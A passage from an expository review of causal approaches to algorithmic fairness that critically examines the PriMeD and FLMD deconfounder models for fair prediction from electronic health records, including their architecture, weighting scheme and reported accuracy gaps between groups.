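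The limits are guaranteed to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and the data cannot confirm that it is. A sensitivity analysis can still support a firm conclusion if every plausible strength of confounding gives the same verdict. In one audit in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), the verdict of non-compliance held at every strength considered. Even at the strongest, the lower confidence limit was about 0.21, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. But for COMPAS, Rho and colleagues could conclude little about sex, because the indirect effect could be anywhere from −6 to 17 percentage points.

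In some settings, data can refute a claim of fairness without an assumption about how strong the confounding is. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives inequalities that data on applicants' sex, department and admission must satisfy if admissions are fair in a path-specific counterfactual sense. A violation would rule out fairness under the assumed causal model, but data that satisfy the inequalities could still come from an unfair process.

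### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Criteria that need no causal model can also mislead, because they depend on how organizations recorded the outcomes. COMPAS researchers know who was arrested or convicted again, not who reoffended. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated how far such problems could distort fairness measures on 14 widely used data sets. For one income predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds, they found that the true gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows if 5 percent of the outcomes were wrong and 5 percent of the population were missing.

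Demographic parity was the most robust criterion in their tests. It compares only predictions, so wrongly recorded outcomes cannot affect it. For the same reason, a lender can satisfy it while making far more mistakes about one group than about the other.

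## A fairness experiment on hospital records

The Parity Medical Deconfounder, or PriMeD, predicts patients' outcomes from hospital records and is designed to be equally accurate for different groups. Liu, Li and Yu (2022), in *Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder*, describe it as the first use of the deconfounder against health disparities in electronic health records. They object that most fairness methods make predictions less accurate. They attribute unequal accuracy to the rarity of some groups in the data and to hidden confounders, such as living habits, genes or socioeconomic status, that affect both patients' records and their outcomes. The first stage of PriMeD addresses both problems, and the second makes the predictions.

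### The first stage: a weighted autoencoder

The first stage is a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model that the spatial deconfounder also uses. An encoder network takes a patient's clinical features x and sensitive attributes s and produces a probability distribution q for a hidden variable z. A decoder network then tries to reconstruct x from z and s. For each patient, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

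L(x, s) = −KL( q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z) ) + average of log p(x | z, s)

The average, taken over random draws of z from q, rewards accurate reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p(z), a standard normal distribution. The first term therefore penalizes the model for storing information in z. Since the decoder already receives s, storing s in z would increase the penalty and hardly improve the reconstruction. This pushes z towards independence from the sensitive attributes.

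The model does for hospital records what including S did for the invented test scores, and it relies on the same assumption that the hidden variable and the attribute are unrelated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be associated but leave the association out of their model. The assumption is hard to defend because one of their sensitive attributes is insurance status and one of their hidden confounders is socioeconomic status.

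The law school tests by Generali Lince and colleagues suggest that the penalty doesn't guarantee independence either. Liu and colleagues could have checked whether z predicts the attributes, but they don't report doing so. Their conclusion mentions a visualization showing that z is free of the attributes' influence, but the paper contains no such figure.

To deal with rare groups, they multiply each patient's L(x, s) by a weight before adding up the total:

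ω = 1 / ( freq(s₁) × … × freq(s_J) )

Here freq(sⱼ) is the share of patients with the same value of attribute j. If 20 percent of patients are non-White and half are women, a non-White woman has a weight of 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 and a White woman has a weight of 2.5. The formula can fail to give rare combinations extra weight. If half of all patients are women and half have public insurance, but only 10 percent are women with public insurance, every patient still has a weight of 4.

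Inverse propensity weighting, which inspired this formula, weights people by the inverse of the probability of their treatment given their confounders. PriMeD's weights depend only on the attributes themselves, so if 60 percent of publicly insured patients and 20 percent of privately insured patients are poor, the same percentages hold after weighting. The weights make rare groups count for more in training, but they do not remove confounding or add information about those groups. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), a fairness evaluation of models for intensive-care data, cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that collecting larger samples and more predictive variables can reduce discrimination without a loss of accuracy.

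### The second stage: a predictor that still uses the attribute

The second stage is a neural network that predicts the outcome ŷ from the clinical features, the sensitive attributes and z:

ŷ = MLP( x ⊙ w_x ; s ⊙ w_s ; z )

MLP is a two-layer network, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network uses z to compute the attention weights w_x and w_s, which determine how much each feature and attribute counts for a given patient. Liu and colleagues treat z as a substitute confounder and expect it to correct the bias in the observed data.

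This stage does not penalize the network for using the sensitive attributes or for treating groups differently, so it can predict a higher risk of death purely because of a patient's insurance. PriMeD therefore does not remove the attribute's influence on the prediction, even if z is perfectly independent of the attribute.

The encoder computes z from x and s, so apart from random noise, z contains no information that the predictor lacks. It may still summarize x and s in a way that helps a network learn from limited data, but z could improve prediction this way without adjusting for confounding.

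PriMeD also doesn't estimate the effect of any clinical feature, whereas the original method uses the substitute confounder to estimate causal effects. The features would be poor candidates for such an analysis because they include diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures, which often affect one another, and the deconfounder doesn't allow causes that do. Liu and colleagues report no predictive check of their factor model.

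### Accuracy and gaps between groups

Liu and colleagues used three data sets. The first, MIMIC-III, contains the records of 46,520 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The task was to predict death, and the sensitive attributes were insurance, ethnicity and gender. The other two come from an American programme that tracks surgical quality; one has 96,441 records of hip replacements and the other has 156,292 of knee replacements. For these, the tasks were to predict another operation, readmission and a prolonged stay, and the sensitive attributes were gender, race and age.

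They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For the task of predicting death, this is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gap is the difference in AUROC between publicly and privately insured patients, or between White and non-White patients. The results for MIMIC-III were:

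| Method | AUROC | Gap by insurance | Gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.6984 | 0.01570 | 0.01802 |
| Reweighting before training | 0.6553 | 0.01378 | 0.01638 |
| Calibrated predictions, adjusted towards equal errors | 0.6810 | 0.01384 | 0.01667 |
| Predictions adjusted towards independence from the attribute | 0.6741 | 0.01463 | 0.01612 |
| Training under a fairness constraint | 0.6889 | 0.01249 | 0.01563 |
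| Fairness method for shifting populations (FuCS) | 0.6944 | 0.01120 | 0.01496 |
| PriMeD | 0.7013 | 0.01123 | 0.01470 |

PriMeD reduced the insurance gap by 28 percent and the ethnicity gap by 18 percent compared with the plain network, and it was slightly more accurate. FuCS had a marginally smaller insurance gap, although Liu and colleagues write that PriMeD was the fairest method on every data set and measure. For prolonged stays after hip replacement, PriMeD reduced the gap by race from 0.0087 to 0.0072 and the gap by age from 0.0099 to 0.0078.

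PriMeD also had the highest AUROC on all seven tasks, beating the plain network by 0.0005 to 0.0085. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage over the other methods to an architecture designed for health records. The comparison is therefore hard to interpret, because PriMeD differs from the other methods in its predictor as well as its approach to fairness. A cleaner test would have given every fairness method the same attention network.

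The absolute differences are small. Given 10,000 pairs from each insurance group, each matching a patient who died with one who survived, the plain network ranks 157 more pairs correctly in one group than in the other, and PriMeD ranks 112 more.

Liu and colleagues call PriMeD's advantage in accuracy significant, but they report no error bars, repeated runs or significance tests. Suppose the test set was a tenth of the MIMIC-III patients and a tenth of those died, which makes about 465 deaths among 4,650 patients. By a rough calculation, an AUROC of 0.70 would then have a standard error of about 0.014, nearly five times PriMeD's gain in accuracy. If those patients were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.028. A model that was equally accurate for both groups would therefore show an average gap of about 0.02 by chance,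 which is larger than any gap in the table. Comparisons between models on the same patients are more precise, because some of the chance variation affects both models equally, but the published figures still do not establish that PriMeD narrowed any gap.

### Why a gap in AUROC is not equalized odds

Liu and colleagues claim, as one of their contributions, that PriMeD achieves equalized odds. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they aim for equal usefulness for each group, which they distinguish from the standard fairness criteria. The second description is more accurate, because equalized odds concerns error rates and the paper doesn't report any.

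A model can have no gap in AUROC and still violate equalized odds badly. Suppose it ranks patients equally well in two insurance groups, and someone then adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of every publicly insured patient. The ranking within each group doesn't change, so neither AUROC changes. But if doctors act whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30 percent, publicly insured patients will have many more false alarms.

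AUROC can also differ between groups when a model estimates every patient's risk exactly. Such a model has an AUROC of 0.66 in a group where half the patients have a 10 percent risk of death and half have a 30 percent risk. Its AUROC is only 0.53 in a group split evenly between risks of 18 and 22 percent, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

This also undermines Liu and colleagues' conclusion that age is a stronger confounder than race, which they infer from the larger gaps by age. Those gaps may be larger simply because risks vary less among patients on one side of the dividing line of 65 years. In the hip data, PriMeD in fact reduced the gap by age by 21 percent, compared with 17 percent for the gap by race.

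### Each stage on its own

Liu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on the knee data to see what each contributes. For the first stage, they predicted outcomes from z alone. For the second, they gave the attention network the recorded data in place of z.

| Version | AUROC, reoperation | Gap by race | AUROC, readmission | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0.6410 | 0.0056 | 0.5903 | 0.0061 |
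| Second stage alone | 0.6748 | 0.0085 | 0.6370 | 0.0080 |
| Both stages | 0.6821 | 0.0055 | 0.6413 | 0.0057 |

Adding z to the attention network reduced the gap by 35 percent for reoperation and 28 percent for readmission, and slightly raised accuracy. These results are the paper's best evidence that the inferred variable is useful, although they also lack error bars.

The small gaps of the first stage alone are less impressive than they look, because a loss of accuracy tends to narrow gaps by itself. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in every group and therefore no gap. For readmission, using z alone reduced the AUROC's margin above 0.5 by a third compared with the second stage, but the gap by less than a quarter.

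The test also cannot separate the effect of the inferred variable, z, from the effect of the weights that favour rare groups, because both versions with z include the weights. To separate them, Liu and colleagues would have needed to train the autoencoder without weights, and the attention network with weights but without z.

### Whether hidden confounders cause the gap

The abstract mentions a pilot study demonstrating that hidden confounders worsen disparities, but the paper does not include this study. The paper's central premise therefore has no direct support.

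Social factors are among the things that PriMeD treats as hidden, so research that measures them bears on the premise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) studied 42,665 adult intensive care patients. They linked records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital's database, to county-level data such as income, education and transport. The added data did not improve predictions of death or readmission overall, but in some subgroups they made the models fairer and their predicted risks more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared false positive rates between groups, which are directly relevant to equalized odds.

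County averages give little information about an individual, and patients of a single hospital tend to come from similar places. Yang and colleagues note that studies with data on individuals' circumstances generally report better predictions. But in a 2023 dissertation, *Causal machine learning for reliable real-world evidence generation in healthcare*, Zhang found that social factors did not significantly change estimates of how patients respond to treatment once the analysis included their clinical features. Those features may already reflect much of a patient's social situation, in which case an ordinary predictor has access to the same information and z may add little.

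### A successor that flips the attribute

Liu, Li and Yu extended their approach to patients with several hospital visits in *A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder* (2023). Their model, the Fair Longitudinal Medical Deconfounder (FLMD), uses a recurrent network to infer a new z for each visit. It reconstructs each clinical feature with a separate network, which comes closer to meeting the deconfounder's requirement that the causes be independent given z.

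The predictor again receives the sensitive attributes, but training now minimizes the sum of two errors (plus a penalty on large network weights):

L_F + λ·L_CF

L_F is the ordinary prediction error, and λ weights the second term. For L_CF, the researchers flip the sensitive attribute, keep the clinical features and z fixed, and measure the error against the patient's real outcome. This trains the network to make the same prediction whichever value of the attribute it receives.

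This addresses PriMeD's direct use of the attribute, but it does not meet Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. In FLMD's own causal diagram, demographics affect the clinical features, so a patient with a different attribute would also have had different features. Flipping the attribute alone has much the same effect as leaving it out, which did not make the insurer's use of car colour fair.

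For readmission after hip replacement, with race as the sensitive attribute, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention network | 0.6373 | 0.00175 |
| Medical deconfounder | 0.6324 | 0.00158 |
| FLMD | 0.6401 | 0.00147 |
| FLMD with inverse propensity weights | 0.6326 | 0.00156 |

Across five tasks and two sensitive attributes, FLMD had the smallest gap in all ten comparisons and the highest accuracy in nine. Adding inverse propensity weights lowered accuracy and widened the gap every time. This suggests that PriMeD's improvement came from something other than weighting, although the researchers here applied the weights as a separate step before training and did not include PriMeD in the comparison.

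These gaps are surprisingly small. The test set contained about 9,600 hip patients. If 5 percent were readmitted and the two groups were equally large, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.02, more than ten times the gap of any method. The earlier paper reported much larger gaps on the same data. For prolonged stays after hip replacement, its plain network had a gap by race of 0.0087, compared with 0.0015 for the plain network in 2023, although their AUROCs were similar (0.740 and 0.724). Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they again give no error bars. They also trained the first stage on all patients, including those in the test set, though without the outcomes.

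In a further test, they altered demographic attributes in part of the training data. FLMD remained more accurate than the other methods and had smaller gaps. A network trained to ignore an attribute should be less affected when that attribute is wrong, whether or not z captures any confounder.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether z can recover a hidden variable. They withheld a yes-or-no variable they call financial dependency, and altered the clinical features and outcomes so that it affected both more strongly. Longer versions of z predicted this variable better, and also improved the predictions of prolonged stays and readmission. So z can retain information about a confounder that shifts many features at once, which is the easiest kind to detect. They don't compare z with the raw features as a predictor of the hidden variable, so the result doesn't show that the factor model was necessary.

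### Replications and other approaches

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated PriMeD, and FLMD appears to be its only direct successor. The 2022 paper does not link to its code, which makes replication harder.

Before PriMeD, Pfohl and colleagues used an autoencoder for fair clinical prediction in their 2019 paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used it to infer how patients' records would differ if a sensitive attribute changed. Their fairness criterion required equal predictions for a real patient and the hypothetical counterpart only if both would have the same outcome. They found that increasing fairness reduced accuracy somewhat, and they stressed that the criterion has no clear meaning without knowing how the data arose.

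Other researchers now examine the causal paths behind a disparity. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) uses American and Australian records to divide racial differences in intensive-care deaths into direct, indirect and confounded parts. The indirect part runs through chronic illness, admission diagnosis and illness severity. Only the Australian data included socioeconomic status as a confounder. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) lets users choose which paths a prediction model should not use, and applies this to heart attacks, lupus, diabetes and schizophrenia.

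The developers of the deconfounder have treated hidden confounding and fairness as separate problems. Zhang, who led the work on the medical deconfounder, infers hidden confounders from prescriptions in one part of the dissertation. A separate part examines whether doctors allocate treatments fairly, and it reports disparities by gender and race among patients with coronary artery disease. *Causal fairness assessment of treatment allocation with electronic health records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Wang and Blei, addresses the same question.
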